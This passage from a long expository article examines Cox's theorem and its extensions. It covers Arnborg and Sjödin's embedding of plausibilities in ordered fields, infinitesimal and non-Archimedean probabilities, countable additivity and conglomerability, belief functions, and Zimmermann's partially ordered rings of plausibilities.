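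Unlike Cox's proof, the construction does not require finding a rescaling function. Suppose plausibilities are the squares of fractions whose denominators are powers of 2, so that heads has plausibility 1/4. Then F is ordinary multiplication, and G(x, y) is (√x + √y)². Adding 1/16 to itself with G gives (1/4 + 1/4)² = 1/4, and adding 1/16 again gives (1/2 + 1/4)² = 9/16. The number 2/3 is now the pair (1/4, 9/16). For heads, G(1/4, 1/4) = 1, so twice the image of its plausibility in the field is 1. The image is therefore 1/2, the probability of heads, so the construction has undone the squaring using only the rules for combining plausibilities.

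### "Unique" and "minimal"

By Theorem 1, the plausibilities embed uniquely in a minimal ordered field. Minimal means that every element of the field can be obtained from the plausibilities by a finite number of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. For example, the fractions whose denominators are powers of 2 embed in the real numbers, but the reals are not minimal for them, because no finite number of these operations on fractions produces √2.

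The minimal field depends on which values the plausibilities take. If one of them is 1/√2, the field must be larger than the rationals. If 1/√2 and the rationals generate all the other values, the minimal field consists of the numbers a + b√2, where a and b are rational. If every real number from 0 to 1 is a plausibility, the minimal field is the reals.

Uniqueness means that the plausibilities can be placed in the minimal field in only one way. Suppose that another ordered field K also contains them, with F and G as its multiplication and addition. The pair (1/2, 3/4) must then correspond to the image of 1/2 divided by the image of 3/4, and every other quotient and every difference is determined in the same way. K therefore contains exactly one copy of the minimal field that keeps the plausibilities in their places. The order within this copy is also fixed, because comparing two quotients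 reduces to comparing two plausibilities.

G also determines the exponent m, which Cox's product rule left open. If adding a value to itself gives certainty, that value must map to 1/2, and any other power of the probabilities would map it to a different number.

### A condition missing from the definition

At the start of the proof of Theorem 1, Arnborg and Sjödin describe S(x) as the only solution y of x + y = 1. In other words, they use

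G(x, S(x)) = 1.

Yet their Definition 1, which lists the properties of a proper plausibility space, does not contain this equation. Its only explicit link between G and S is that S determines where G has a value.

The omission matters if one reads the definition literally. Suppose the plausibilities are all the real numbers from 0 to 1, with F(x, y) = xy, G(x, y) = x + y and S(x) = (1 − √x)². S is strictly decreasing, S(0) = 1 and S(S(x)) = x. F and G are ordinary multiplication and addition, so they obey the laws of algebra wherever they are defined. These plausibilities embed in the real numbers if the embedding has to preserve only F and G. But S(x) is not 1 − x, so the sum rule for A and "not A" fails. For example, S(0.36) = 0.16, and 0.36 + 0.16 is 0.52 rather than 1.

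The counterexample combines the S of one scale with the G of another. Its S is the one that squared probabilities require. It causes no trouble on that scale, because G(x, y) is (√x + √y)² and so G(0.36, 0.16) = (0.6 + 0.4)² = 1.

Whether the counterexample satisfies the definition depends on what associativity means for a function that does not always have a value. In the proof of Theorem 1, Arnborg and Sjödin say that (x + y) + z and x + (y + z) are equal if both have values, which is true of the counterexample. Elsewhere they also require that if one side has a value, so does the other. The counterexample fails this stronger condition at x = y = 1/4 and z = 1/16. The sum x + y = 1/2 has a value because S(1/4) = 1/4, and (x + y) + z has a value because S(1/2) is about 0.086, which is more than 1/16. But y + z = 5/16, and S(5/16) is about 0.194, which is less than 1/4, so x + (y + z) has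 no value.

The stronger condition also implies the missing equation, x + S(x) = 1. Let u = x + S(x), and suppose that u is less than 1. Then S(u) is greater than 0, and u + S(u) has a value. By the stronger form of associativity, x + (S(x) + S(u)) also has a value, so S(x) + S(u) is at most S(x). This is impossible, because adding S(u) to S(x) must give something greater than S(x). So u = 1.

A simpler argument works for actual propositions. A and "not A" exclude each other, and "A or not A" is certain, so if A has plausibility x and "not A" has plausibility S(x), then G(x, S(x)) = 1. The definition omits this equation, but it holds in any model that satisfies Sufficiency and agrees with logic, so combining Theorems 1 and 2 is safe. Only a purely algebraic treatment of Definition 1 needs to add the equation or require the stronger form of associativity.

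### Finite models

In his paper on the counterexample, Halpern left open whether suitable stronger assumptions would give Cox's result in finite settings. Arnborg and Sjödin report that they proved in *Bayes Rules in Finite Models* (2000) that Refinability is one such assumption. If a model has finitely many plausibility values and satisfies Sufficiency, Monotonicity, agreement with logic and Refinability, then its plausibility values can be rescaled to standard real-valued probabilities.

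These conditions do not include closedness, and could not, because a closed set of values is infinite unless it contains only 0 and 1. The model can stay finite, but it must always be possible to refine it without contradiction, no matter how many refinements came before. The twelve-outcome system fails this test after three additions.

The embedding theorem helps explain why the finite result is true. Suppose a refinable model has n possible outcomes. Refining it without end leads to a closed set of values, which fits inside some ordered field. In that field the outcomes have positive values p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ that add up to 1, and every conditional plausibility in the model is a quotient of two sums of these values. Each comparison of two conditional plausibilities is then an inequality or equation between polynomials in p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ with integer coefficients, and a finite model has only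 finitely many such comparisons.

The logician Alfred Tarski proved that if a finite list of this kind has a solution in some ordered field, it also has one in the real numbers. The real solution assigns an ordinary probability to each outcome and preserves every comparison between conditional plausibilities, including ties, so replacing each plausibility with the corresponding probability is a rescaling. These probabilities may not be unique. If a model has only two outcomes and one is less plausible than the other, probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 would preserve every comparison in the model, and so would 0.2 and 0.8.

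An infinite model can contain infinitely many comparisons, and there may be no set of real numbers that satisfies them all. Arnborg and Sjödin found infinite refinable models whose plausibilities are real numbers but cannot be rescaled into standard probabilities. They could have added an assumption to exclude these models, but instead they accepted them and allowed infinitesimal probabilities.

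## Infinitesimals, and what forces plausibilities to be real numbers

Arnborg and Sjödin's embedding theorem puts plausibilities inside an ordered field, but that field may contain infinitesimals. They call probability with values in such a field "extended probability".

One of the simplest fields with infinitesimals consists of the rational functions of a variable e, which are fractions whose numerator and denominator are polynomials in e. Examples are 3 + 2e and (1 + e²)/(2 − e), and they add and multiply as in school algebra. One function is larger than another if its value is larger for every small enough positive number e. For example, 100e is less than 1/1,000 because the inequality holds for every positive e below 1/100,000. By the same test, e is positive but smaller than every positive real number, e² is smaller than e/n for every positive whole number n, and 1/e is larger than every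 whole number.

Arnborg and Sjödin also mention John Conway's surreal numbers, a much larger field that contains a copy of every other ordered field. The surreal numbers are too complex to represent easily in a computer, and the rational functions are enough for most purposes here.

Infinitesimals allow division in cases where real-valued probabilities would be zero. Suppose A has probability e, a positive infinitesimal, and "A and C" has probability e/3. Then the probability of C given A is (e/3)/e = 1/3, an ordinary real number. With real-valued probabilities, A and "A and C" would both have probability 0, and 0/0 is undefined.

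Infinitesimal probabilities also affect learning. Suppose someone gives infinitesimal probability e to the hypothesis that a coin has two heads, and otherwise takes the coin to be fair. Ten heads in a row multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, from e/(1 − e) to 1,024e/(1 − e). The odds remain infinitesimal after any finite run of heads, but they rise with each head, whereas a probability of 0 would stay at 0.

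### When the field fits inside the real numbers

An ordered field can be embedded in the real numbers exactly when it is Archimedean. The proof uses the fractions, which every ordered field contains because it contains 1 and allows addition, subtraction and division. Let x and y be two elements of an Archimedean field, with x less than y. Their difference is not infinitesimal, so it is greater than 1/n for some n. Consecutive multiples of 1/n are therefore closer together than x and y are, so one of these multiples lies between x and y.

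Different elements therefore have different sets of fractions below them. We can send each element to the real number that has the same fractions below it, and this map preserves order, sums and products. In the field of rational functions, the map would not be one-to-one. The fractions below e and 2e are the same, namely 0 and the negative ones, so both elements would go to 0.

If the minimal field for some plausibilities contains an infinitesimal, then one of the plausibilities is infinitesimal. This is because every positive element of the field is a quotient a/c of two plausibilities. Since c is at most 1, a is no larger than a/c, so a is infinitesimal whenever a/c is. Therefore, if no plausibility is infinitesimal, the field is Archimedean, and embedding it in the real numbers rescales the plausibilities to ordinary probabilities.

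Conversely, if some plausibility x is infinitesimal, the plausibilities cannot be rescaled to probabilities. Any finite number of copies of x add up to less than 1, so a rescaling would have to send x to a positive real number r with nr at most 1 for every positive integer n. No such real number exists.

### Assumptions that exclude infinitesimals

Fine assumed an Archimedean condition directly. Using G to combine a non-zero plausibility x with itself repeatedly gives x, 2x, 3x and so on. Fine's condition is that some multiple Nx eventually exceeds S(x), so another copy cannot be added. If x is 0.03, then S(x) is 0.97, and 33 copies make 0.99. If x is the infinitesimal e, every multiple stays below 1 − e, so the condition fails. Michael Hardy's 2002 derivation from comparisons alone also has an Archimedean condition.

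Arnborg and Sjödin's condition, separability, involves only F. As before, xⁿ stands for n copies of x combined with F. A model is separable if for any x less than y, and any c strictly between 0 and 1, there are whole numbers n and m such that

xⁿ < cᵐ < yⁿ.

For x = 0.5, y = 0.6 and c = 0.9, we can take n = 1 and m = 5, because 0.9⁵ is about 0.59. For x = e and y = 2e, no such n and m exist, because every power of 0.9 is greater than every power of 2e.

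They introduced separability as a weaker substitute for the continuity of F, which Paris and others had assumed. Continuity excludes infinitesimals. Suppose that plausibilities are real numbers, and that F is continuous and strictly increasing on the whole interval from 0 to 1, except where an input is 0. Let h be the plausibility of heads on a fair coin. The powers h, h², h³, ... decrease, so they approach some limit L. Since F(h, hⁿ) = hⁿ⁺¹, continuity gives F(h, L) = L. But F(1, L) is also L, and if L were positive, a strictly increasing F could not give the same output for h and 1. So L is 0, and the powers of h eventually fall below any positive plausibility. No positive plausibility is therefore infinitesimal, since an infinitesimal would have to be smaller than every power of h.

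Arnborg and Sjödin see conditions like these as different ways of saying that one does not accept infinitesimal probabilities. They found none very compelling, except possibly the assumption that plausibilities are real numbers, and that assumption does not exclude infinitesimals.

### Real values are not enough

Van Horn argued that it is reasonable to use real numbers for plausibility because we use them to measure time, distance, temperature and every other magnitude. In *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, Bottazzi and Katz (2025) quote the philosopher Kenny Easwaran for a similar premise, that the real numbers are enough to describe every physical quantity. But real numbers can label plausibilities without behaving like probabilities, as the following example shows.

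In one model, a point is chosen at random on a line from 0 to 1, where the positions are rational functions of e with rational coefficients. Each proposition is that the point lies in one of finitely many intervals, each of which includes its left end but not its right. The plausibility of A given C is the total length of "A and C" divided by that of C. For example, "the point is below e" has plausibility e. This is extended probability, so suitable functions F, S and G exist. The model is also refinable, because taking the first fraction p of each interval in A gives a subcase with plausibility p given A.

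A finite list of whole numbers is enough to specify each plausibility, so all the plausibilities can be arranged in a single endless list. We can now go down the list and give each one a fraction as its label, always choosing a label that keeps the order correct. There is always room, because between any two fractions there is another. For instance:

| Plausibility | 0 | e² | e | 2e | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
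| Label | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1 |

On the new scale, F(1/4, 1/4) = 1/8 because e × e = e², and G(1/4, 1/4) = 3/8 because e + e = 2e. Every plausibility is now a real number, but no rescaling can turn the system into real-valued probability, because G can combine any number of copies of 1/4 without reaching certainty.

The coefficients must be rational for this to work. If they could be any real numbers, there would be a separate interval from r to r + e for every real number r between 0 and 1. An order-preserving map into the real numbers would send these to separate intervals, each containing a different rational number, but there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are rational numbers. Requiring plausibilities to be real numbers therefore excludes some fields with infinitesimals but not others.

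The example also comes close to satisfying all five of Paris's conditions. Georg Cantor's method for matching two orders lets us choose the labels so that they are exactly the fractions from 0 to 1. The density assumption then holds, S is decreasing, and F is strictly increasing and continuous at all the values in use. The example fails only the condition that F be continuous and strictly increasing on the whole interval, which includes irrational numbers that no proposition has as its plausibility. Paris's theorem thus depends on how F behaves at unused values, much as Cox's proof depended on associativity for triples that no chain has.

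*On the foundations of Bayesianism* (2001) contains the counterexample that led Arnborg and Sjödin to accept infinitesimals. The counterexample has the same main features as the example with intervals, and their embedding theorem implies that no rescaling exists for the same reason in both. If further refinement never produced an infinitesimal, the field would be Archimedean and would supply a rescaling.

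### A fair lottery over the whole numbers

Because Arnborg and Sjödin showed that real-valued probability is enough for finite refinable models, the case for infinitesimals depends mainly on infinite problems. The usual example is a lottery that draws one of the numbers 1, 2, 3, ..., all equally probable. If each number had a positive real probability p, any collection of more than 1/p numbers would have total probability above 1. Each number must therefore have probability 0, even though one of them will be drawn. Bottazzi and Katz use this argument to show that no real-valued probability on infinitely many equally probable outcomes can be regular, meaning that it gives every possible event positive probability.

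With infinitesimals, each number can have probability e, so any k numbers together have probability ke. If we learn that the winning number is 1, 2 or 3, the probability of 1 becomes e/(3e) = 1/3. Supporters of regularity value this, and they also want to distinguish the very improbable from the impossible. *Infinitesimal Probabilities* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2018) develops a theory that combines regularity with "perfect additivity", an addition rule for infinite as well as finite collections of exclusive events. Statisticians have a practical interest too, because they sometimes start from an "improper prior", whose total weight is infinite, such as equal weight on every whole number. Arnborg and Sjödin note that in extended probability such a prior is a proper distribution with infinitesimal densities.

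The argument from conditional probability is weaker in Cox's framework than elsewhere, because Cox took (A|C) as basic and did not define it as a quotient. So "1 wins", given that 1, 2 or 3 wins, can have plausibility 1/3 even if each of the three has plausibility 0 in the lottery as a whole. The rule for "and" then gives F(1/3, 0) = 0, which matches the plausibility of "1 wins" in the whole lottery. *Symmetry arguments against regular probability* (Parker 2019) attributes a related point to Easwaran, that a probability model already specifies which events include which others, so the numbers need not also separate the improbable from the impossible.

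### Regularity and symmetry

In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that regularity fails even if probabilities can be infinitesimal. He considered a fair coin tossed once a second forever. Let a be the probability that every toss lands heads, and b the probability that every toss after the first does. The first toss is independent of the rest, so a = b/2. But the two events are of exactly the same type, except that one series starts a second later, so Williamson concluded that a = b. Then a = a/2, so a = 0 in any ordered field, even though every toss could land heads.

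The disputed step is a = b. Parker supports it with two premises: the laws of physics are the same at all times and places, and these laws and local circumstances together determine the chance of an event. David Lewis's principle that degrees of belief should follow known chances extends the conclusion from chance to belief.

Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, replied that the argument shows a failure of shift-invariance in the usual model of repeated tosses, not of regularity. Once infinitesimals are allowed, dropping the first toss changes the probability. Parker objects that Williamson compared the physical events, whereas Howson compares the sets that represent them in a mathematical model, and those sets do differ. Howson (2019), in *A better way of framing Williamson's coin-tossing argument*, restated the argument in terms of shifts and still rejected it.

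Bottazzi and Katz question the model itself. They prefer the hyperreal numbers, which Abraham Robinson introduced in the 1960s. These extend the real numbers with infinitesimals and infinite numbers, and a "transfer principle" carries many theorems about the real numbers over to them. In this setting, a series can have H tosses, where H is an infinite whole number. The probability that all land heads is 1/2ᴴ. Without the first toss it is 1/2ᴴ⁻¹, which is twice as large, as expected for a series that is one toss shorter.

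This is a reasonable way to model a vast number of tosses, but it does not answer Williamson's example. Williamson stipulated one toss for each ordinary whole number, and Bottazzi and Katz acknowledge in a footnote that a series of H tosses cannot represent such a sequence. Their stronger point is that nobody knows whether a physical infinite sequence exists, so the example may concern only a mathematical idealisation.

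Parker's other main example is a random spin of a spinner, which needs no infinite stretch of time. An endless sequence of points p₀, p₁, p₂, ... is marked on a circle, each one radian further round than the last. The points never repeat, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational. Rotating the set by one radian gives p₁, p₂, p₃, ..., which is the same set without p₀. If a random spin is equally likely to land in a set and in any rotated copy of it, removing p₀ makes no difference to the probability, so p₀ has probability 0. A supporter of regularity must therefore deny that a perfectly symmetrical spinner is possible. Bottazzi and Katz accept this, arguing that symmetry under rotation by every real angle is not an essential feature of a physical spinner.

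The philosopher Alexander Pruss prefers real-valued probability because it keeps these symmetries. It has a drawback too, since under the standard axioms of set theory the usual measure of length leaves the probability of some sets of points on the circle undefined.

Pruss also objects that infinitesimal probabilities contain more detail than any evidence could determine. In the lottery, if we pair the numbers as (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on, odd and even numbers seem equally probable. If we leave 1 alone and pair the rest as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, the odd numbers seem more probable by e. Knowing that each number has the same probability does not settle which is right. The size of e is also arbitrary, because doubling it gives each number probability 2e but leaves every preference between bets with ordinary payoffs unchanged.

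*Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* (2020) answers that Pruss's alternative probabilities are "external", meaning that the transfer principle does not apply to them. The paper argues that restricting the theory to internal functions removes the need to choose among them. Once H is fixed as the number of tickets, 1/H is the only fair probability. But for an actual lottery over the whole numbers, there is no reason to choose H over 2H.

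Using a simpler field would not avoid the difficulty. *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals* (2020) reports that probabilities in the other fields Pruss suggested are less expressive. For example, if e = 1/H, the probability of H heads in a row is (1/2)^(1/e), which is not a rational function of e, so the field of rational functions in e does not contain it.

The dispute means that, in a Cox-style theorem, neither real values nor infinitesimals follow from the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Arnborg and Sjödin add that when people use plausibilities only to maximise expected utility, they can treat values that differ by an infinitesimal as equal. Accepting infinitesimals therefore has little practical effect, though it changes what the theorem proves.

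### Countable additivity

Kolmogorov's axioms require countable additivity, which means that if the events A₁, A₂, A₃, ... exclude one another, the probability that one of them occurs is the infinite sum of their probabilities. Howson (2024) notes in *Beyond finite additivity* that, given the other axioms, this is equivalent to a continuity axiom, under which the probabilities of a sequence of events must approach 0 if each event includes the next and no outcome belongs to all of them.

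The fair lottery violates both forms. With real values, each number has probability 0 and the infinite sum is 0, but some number is certain to win. Likewise, "the winning number is above n" has probability 1 for every n, although no number is above every n. Under countable additivity, any lottery over the whole numbers must therefore be biased, with more than 99 percent of the probability on some finite set of numbers. De Finetti thought a rule of rational belief should not require this, and accepted only finite additivity.

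Cox's derivation also stops at finite additivity. In *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, Terenin and Draper get countable additivity by adding an axiom they call sequential continuity. It requires that if a sequence of ever weaker propositions approaches A, their plausibilities rise towards that of A. For mutually exclusive propositions, finite additivity makes the sum of the first n probabilities equal to the probability that one of the first n propositions is true. By sequential continuity, this sum approaches the probability that at least one proposition in the whole sequence is true.

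The proof is correct, and it does not depend on the part of their theorem that fails for dice. But the axiom is hardly weaker than its conclusion, because the two are equivalent for real-valued, finitely additive probabilities. Terenin and Draper justify the axiom by Jaynes's idea that small changes in propositions should produce small changes in plausibility. Someone who believes in the fair lottery will deny that the change from "the winning number is at most n" to "some number wins" is small, because the first has plausibility 0 for every finite n and gets no closer to the second as n grows.

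Sequential continuity also excludes infinitesimals in any model with endless tosses of a fair coin. The probability of at least one head in n tosses is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and as n grows this must approach the probability of at least one head in the endless sequence. If the field contains a positive infinitesimal e, a sequence with a limit must eventually stay within e of it, so successive terms must eventually differ by less than 2e. Here they differ by 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which is always larger than 2e, so there is no limit. Defenders of infinitesimals therefore need a different rule for infinite sums. In the hyperreal approach, Bottazzi and Katz use additivity over collections with an infinite whole number H of members, and they point out that rounding the results to the nearest real numbers can still give a countably additive probability.

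### Conglomerability

A more intuitive argument for countable additivity uses a property that de Finetti named conglomerability. Suppose that exactly one of the cases E₁, E₂, E₃, ... is true. Conglomerability requires the probability of any proposition C to lie within the range of its probabilities given each case. For example, if C has probability at least 0.7 given each case, its overall probability must be at least 0.7. This follows from the rules of probability when there are finitely many cases, because the probability of C is a weighted average of its probabilities given each case, but it can fail when there are infinitely many.

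The mathematician Lester Dubins gave an example in which someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and then announces a whole number. If the coin lands heads, the number n has probability 1/2ⁿ. If it lands tails, the number comes from the fair lottery. Suppose the number is 5. It had probability 1/32 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails, so the coin must have landed heads. The same reasoning works for every number, so an observer gives heads a probability of 1/2 before the announcement while knowing that any number announced will make heads certain.

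Giving each lottery number an infinitesimal probability e does not remove the problem, because the probability of tails after hearing 5 is then e/(1/32 + e), which is no longer 0 but still infinitesimal. A finite lottery removes it because the large numbers favor tails and balance the small ones. With 1,000 tickets, for example, any number from 10 to 1,000 makes tails more probable than heads. A hyperreal lottery with H tickets works the same way, but only because it includes infinite ticket numbers that the original lottery lacks. Jaynes's policy of allowing infinite sets only as limits of finite ones avoids the example, because every lottery on the way to the limit is finite.

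In 1984 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proved that such failures are unavoidable without countable additivity. A real-valued probability on a family of events closed under infinite sequences of "or" is conglomerable for every infinite list of cases exactly when it is countably additive. Any finitely additive probability is a mixture of a countably additive part and a part that is like the fair lottery, and they showed that the weight of the second part is the largest amount by which conglomerability can fail. In Dubins's example this weight is 1/2, which equals the gap between 1/2 and certainty.

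In a retrospective that he added in 2015 to his paper with Sjödin, Arnborg discusses the theorem and suggests that conglomerability may be a more compelling axiom than sequential continuity. He calls its failure absurd, but asks whether his reaction is "just unwillingness to change habits". The failure of conglomerability is a strong reason to give up the fair lottery, since a reasoner who knows that every possible answer to a question will raise a probability to 1 seems to have grounds for raising it already. But conglomerability does not follow from Cox's rules, because they combine only finitely many propositions at a time.

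## Plausibilities that cannot all be compared

Arnborg and Sjödin's embedding of plausibilities into an ordered field requires that any two plausibilities be comparable, even if the propositions are unrelated and there is little evidence about either. Van Horn says that representing plausibility with a single number is arguably the most fundamental difference between Bayesian methods and their rivals.

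### Belief and doubt

Glenn Shafer, who developed the theory of belief functions in his 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, objected that one number cannot express both belief and doubt. His Bel(A) measures how strongly the evidence supports A, and the doubt about A is Bel(not A). Someone with no evidence has Bel(A) = 0 and Bel(not A) = 0. Someone who knows A is false has Bel(A) = 0 and Bel(not A) = 1. Cox's function S cannot exist for Bel, because S(0) would have to be both 0 and 1.

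Shafer asked whether there is life in orbit around the star Sirius. Most people know nothing about this, so they might give "life" and "no life" a probability of 1/2 each. But they could also list three possibilities: life, planets without life, and no planets. If they give these equal probabilities, the probability of life is 1/3. A belief function avoids the conflict by assigning zero support to both life and its absence, whichever list they use.

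Van Horn replied that nobody is completely ignorant in practice, though he accepted complete ignorance as a useful limiting case. He preferred to reply that the two lists express different information. The longer list omits "life without planets", so anyone who uses it knows that life needs planets. Someone who did not know this would list four combinations, two of them with life, and would again give life a probability of 1/2.

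This reply removes the contradiction but leaves open which number a person who knows something about life should use. Anyone who adds that life needs planets with liquid water has four possibilities and gives life a probability of 1/4, and a biologist could add more conditions. Van Horn acknowledged that Bayesians have too many methods for representing ignorance and don't agree on which is right, but he took the rapid spread of Bayesian methods among scientists as a sign that the problem is not serious in practice.

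Van Horn also defended the rule for "not" in a 1999 email exchange with Philippe Smets, another advocate of belief functions. He argued that any evidence for A is evidence against "not A", so raising one's belief in A without lowering one's belief in "not A" makes sense only if both could be true. This does not follow if belief means support. One of Shafer's main examples is a partially reliable witness. Suppose a witness with a 60 percent chance of being reliable reports life near Sirius. If the witness is reliable, there is life, and otherwise the report is no evidence either way. Bel(life) rises from 0 to 0.6, while Bel(no life) stays at 0 because it had no support to begin with.

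In the same exchange, Van Horn called it absurd to put upper or lower bounds on one's own probabilities, as if one were unsure of one's own state of knowledge. Kathryn Blackmond Laskey answered, "Are you sure of your state of knowledge? I'm not." Van Horn then suggested speaking of a "state of information", meaning the facts, measurements and experience someone can lay out before starting on a problem. But laying out the information does not by itself produce a number, as the example of Sirius shows.

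Dubois and Prade, in *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning*, similarly complain that the Bayesian approach does not represent partial ignorance in an unbiased way. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) raises a statistical objection, arguing that additive beliefs always tend to give some false hypotheses high probability. For example, suppose a length is measured with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1 cm, and the statistician starts with no preference among lengths. The hypothesis that the length is not within 0.01 cm of its true value is false. But an interval 0.02 cm wide never gets a probability above 0.8 percent, so this false hypothesis gets at least 99.2 percent whatever the measurement.

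A Bayesian can answer that only someone who already knew the length could have picked out this hypothesis, and that for everyone else, any given interval this narrow really is improbable. The example is more worrying for a scientist who wants high probabilities to be a reliable guide to the truth of every hypothesis. Giving up additivity does not by itself guarantee this, so the paper adds a further condition called validity.

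### Partial orders from sets of total orders

Friedman and Halpern developed plausibility measures, a very general alternative to single numbers that gives each event a value from a partially ordered set. *Plausibility measures on test spaces* (Fritz and Leifer, 2015) defines them so that an event is never more plausible than one it implies, and impossibility ranks strictly below certainty. The paper extends the idea to quantum experiments, where not all events can be checked together.

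One way to get such a measure is to start with several probability distributions and no view about which is right. A is at most as plausible as B if A is at most as probable as B under every distribution. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.3 and a train strike 0.5, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Rain and the strike are incomparable. If both forecasters give a flood 0.1, the flood is less plausible than either rain or the strike.

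Plausibility measures need not have functions F, S and G, so by themselves they provide no calculus. Arnborg and Sjödin wanted to keep these functions while allowing incomparable values. They therefore assumed that every partially ordered system comes from a family of totally ordered ones, and that A is more plausible than B exactly when it is more plausible in every member of the family. Their embedding theorem then applies to each member, giving a set of extended probability distributions. The robustness assumption, as this is called, is named after robust Bayesian statistics, which uses a set of distributions instead of one.

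Arnborg and Sjödin admitted that they had no compelling argument for this assumption. It would be harmless if it concerned only the order, because every partial order is the intersection of some total orders. But each of these total orders must also respect F, S and G.

There is a similar result for preferences. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A representation of partially ordered preferences*, weakened the usual axioms so that a person may have no preference between two options without being indifferent between them. They proved that a set of expected utilities can represent such preferences. But their result relies on axioms about choice, which Cox avoided.

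### Zimmermann's ring theorem

Zimmermann (2013), in *Algebraic Uncertainty Theory*, derived an arithmetic for partially ordered plausibilities without the robustness assumption. His seven axioms apply to a whole collection of problems that share one set of values:

1. The plausibility of A determines that of "not A".
2. The plausibilities of A given B, and of B, determine that of "A and B".
3. The plausibilities of "A and B", and of B, determine that of A given B, unless B is impossible.
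4. If A implies B, then A is at most as plausible as B.
5. If one value is at most as high as another, some problem has propositions A and B with these values, where A implies B.
6. Any two problems can be combined into one in which information about either leaves the other unchanged.
7. Adding background information to a problem gives another problem in the collection.

Zimmermann constructs G from F and S, so "or" needs no axiom of its own. For example, let plausibilities be ordinary probabilities, and suppose A and B exclude each other and have plausibilities 0.3 and 0.2. Then "not B" has plausibility 0.8. Since A implies "not B", A given "not B" has plausibility 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so "not A" given "not B" has 0.625. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.5 for "neither A nor B", which leaves 0.5 for "A or B". The same steps define G on any scale, with the third axiom supplying the division.

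The proof of cancellation, the law that ab = ac implies b = c unless a is 0, also uses the third axiom instead of a total order. In his 2015 retrospective, Arnborg called the axiom clever and plausible but said he could not yet see how compelling it was.

Zimmermann proved from these axioms that the values can be embedded in a partially ordered commutative ring. A ring has addition, subtraction and multiplication, but dividing by a nonzero element may be impossible. In this ring, F becomes multiplication, and the value of "A or B" is the sum of the values of A and B when the two propositions are exclusive.

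In the example of the two forecasters, the plausibility of rain is the pair (0.3, 0.6), and that of no rain is (0.7, 0.4). Pairs add and multiply one entry at a time. They do not form a field, because (1, 0) × (0, 1) = (0, 0), and in a field a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero.

The axioms do not allow every collection of pairs, however. Suppose the first forecaster considers B impossible and the second gives it 0.5, so its value is (0, 0.5). Take two propositions independent of B, with values (0.2, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.5). The conjunction of either with B has the value (0, 0.25), which violates the third axiom because the original value cannot be recovered from that of the conjunction. The forecasters must therefore agree about which propositions are impossible.

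This also means that under Zimmermann's axioms one pair is lower than another only if it is lower for both forecasters, whereas Fritz and Leifer's example allows a tie for one of them. If (0.5, 0.5) counted as lower than (0.5, 0.6), then by the fifth axiom there would be propositions A and B with these values, where A implies B, and "B but not A" would have the forbidden value (0, 0.1).

Zimmermann also proved that the order must be total if any two values have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The pairs do not meet this condition. For example, (0.3, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.4) have no least upper bound, because any upper bound must have a first entry above 0.5 and a second above 0.6, and there is no lowest such pair.

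Under further conditions, each value splits into an ordinary number, a width and an "interaction term". For rain, (0.3, 0.6) = 0.3 + 0.3 × (0, 1). The first 0.3 is the lower of the two probabilities, the second is the gap between them, and the pair (0, 1) shows which forecaster gives the higher figure. Arnborg warned that the lower numbers are not a probability distribution. Here they are 0.3 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, which add up to 0.7 rather than 1.

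### From a ring to a set of distributions

Arnborg then argued that Zimmermann's theorem makes the robustness assumption unnecessary. If every such ring fits inside a product of ordered fields, each plausibility is a list with one element from each field, just as the pairs are lists of two, and each position in the list gives an extended probability distribution. He said he had "just informally proved" this, assuming Refinability.

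His argument starts from Garrett Birkhoff's theorem that the elements of any ring can be represented as lists whose entries come from simpler rings that cannot be split further. By a theorem in Neal McCoy's textbook on rings, each of these simpler rings is a field, provided that no power of a nonzero element is 0. It is enough to rule out nonzero elements whose square is 0, because such an element exists whenever some power of a nonzero element is 0.

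To exclude them, Arnborg supposes that some plausibility a is nonzero but a² = 0. By Refinability, a possible proposition A has two independent subcases, B₁ and B₂, each with plausibility a given A. Their conjunction has plausibility a² = 0, so B₁ and B₂ cannot both be true. But B₁ is possible, and by independence B₂ still has the nonzero plausibility a after we learn B₁, so both can be true, which is a contradiction.

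The argument shows that no plausibility has this property, but the theorem is about the simpler rings, which may contain elements that correspond to nothing in the original ring. For example, the integers can be represented by their remainders after division by 4, 9, 25 and the squares of the other primes. Among remainders after division by 4, the element 2 is nonzero but its square is 0, although no nonzero integer has a square of 0.

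Another theorem of McCoy's, which Arnborg cites as slightly weaker, repairs this step. If no nonzero element of a commutative ring squares to 0, the ring's elements can be represented by lists whose entries come from integral domains, and each integral domain fits inside a field.

#### A probability and its rate of change

A second gap is harder to close, because the ring also contains differences of plausibilities. In a totally ordered system, the larger of two plausibilities minus the smaller is itself a plausibility. If two plausibilities are incomparable, their difference need not be a plausibility, so Refinability does not apply to it.

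To see that this matters, let each plausibility consist of a probability and the rate at which it is changing. We can write it as a + bd, where a is the probability, b is the rate, and d is a symbol with d² = 0. Multiplication then follows the product rule of calculus:

(a + bd)(p + qd) = ap + (aq + bp)d.

The values are 0, 1 and every a + bd with a strictly between 0 and 1. One value is lower than another if its probability is lower, so two values with the same probability and different rates are incomparable. Every nonzero value has a positive a, so division by it is possible and its square is not 0. Zimmermann's axioms hold for the same reasons as for ordinary probabilities.

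Now let x = 0.5 and y = 0.5 + 0.1d. Then x² + y² and 2xy are both 0.5 + 0.1d, so (x − y)² = 0, which implies x = y in any ordered field. Every distribution in the set would therefore give x and y the same probability, although they are different plausibilities, so no set of extended probability distributions can represent this system.

#### Fields without a total order

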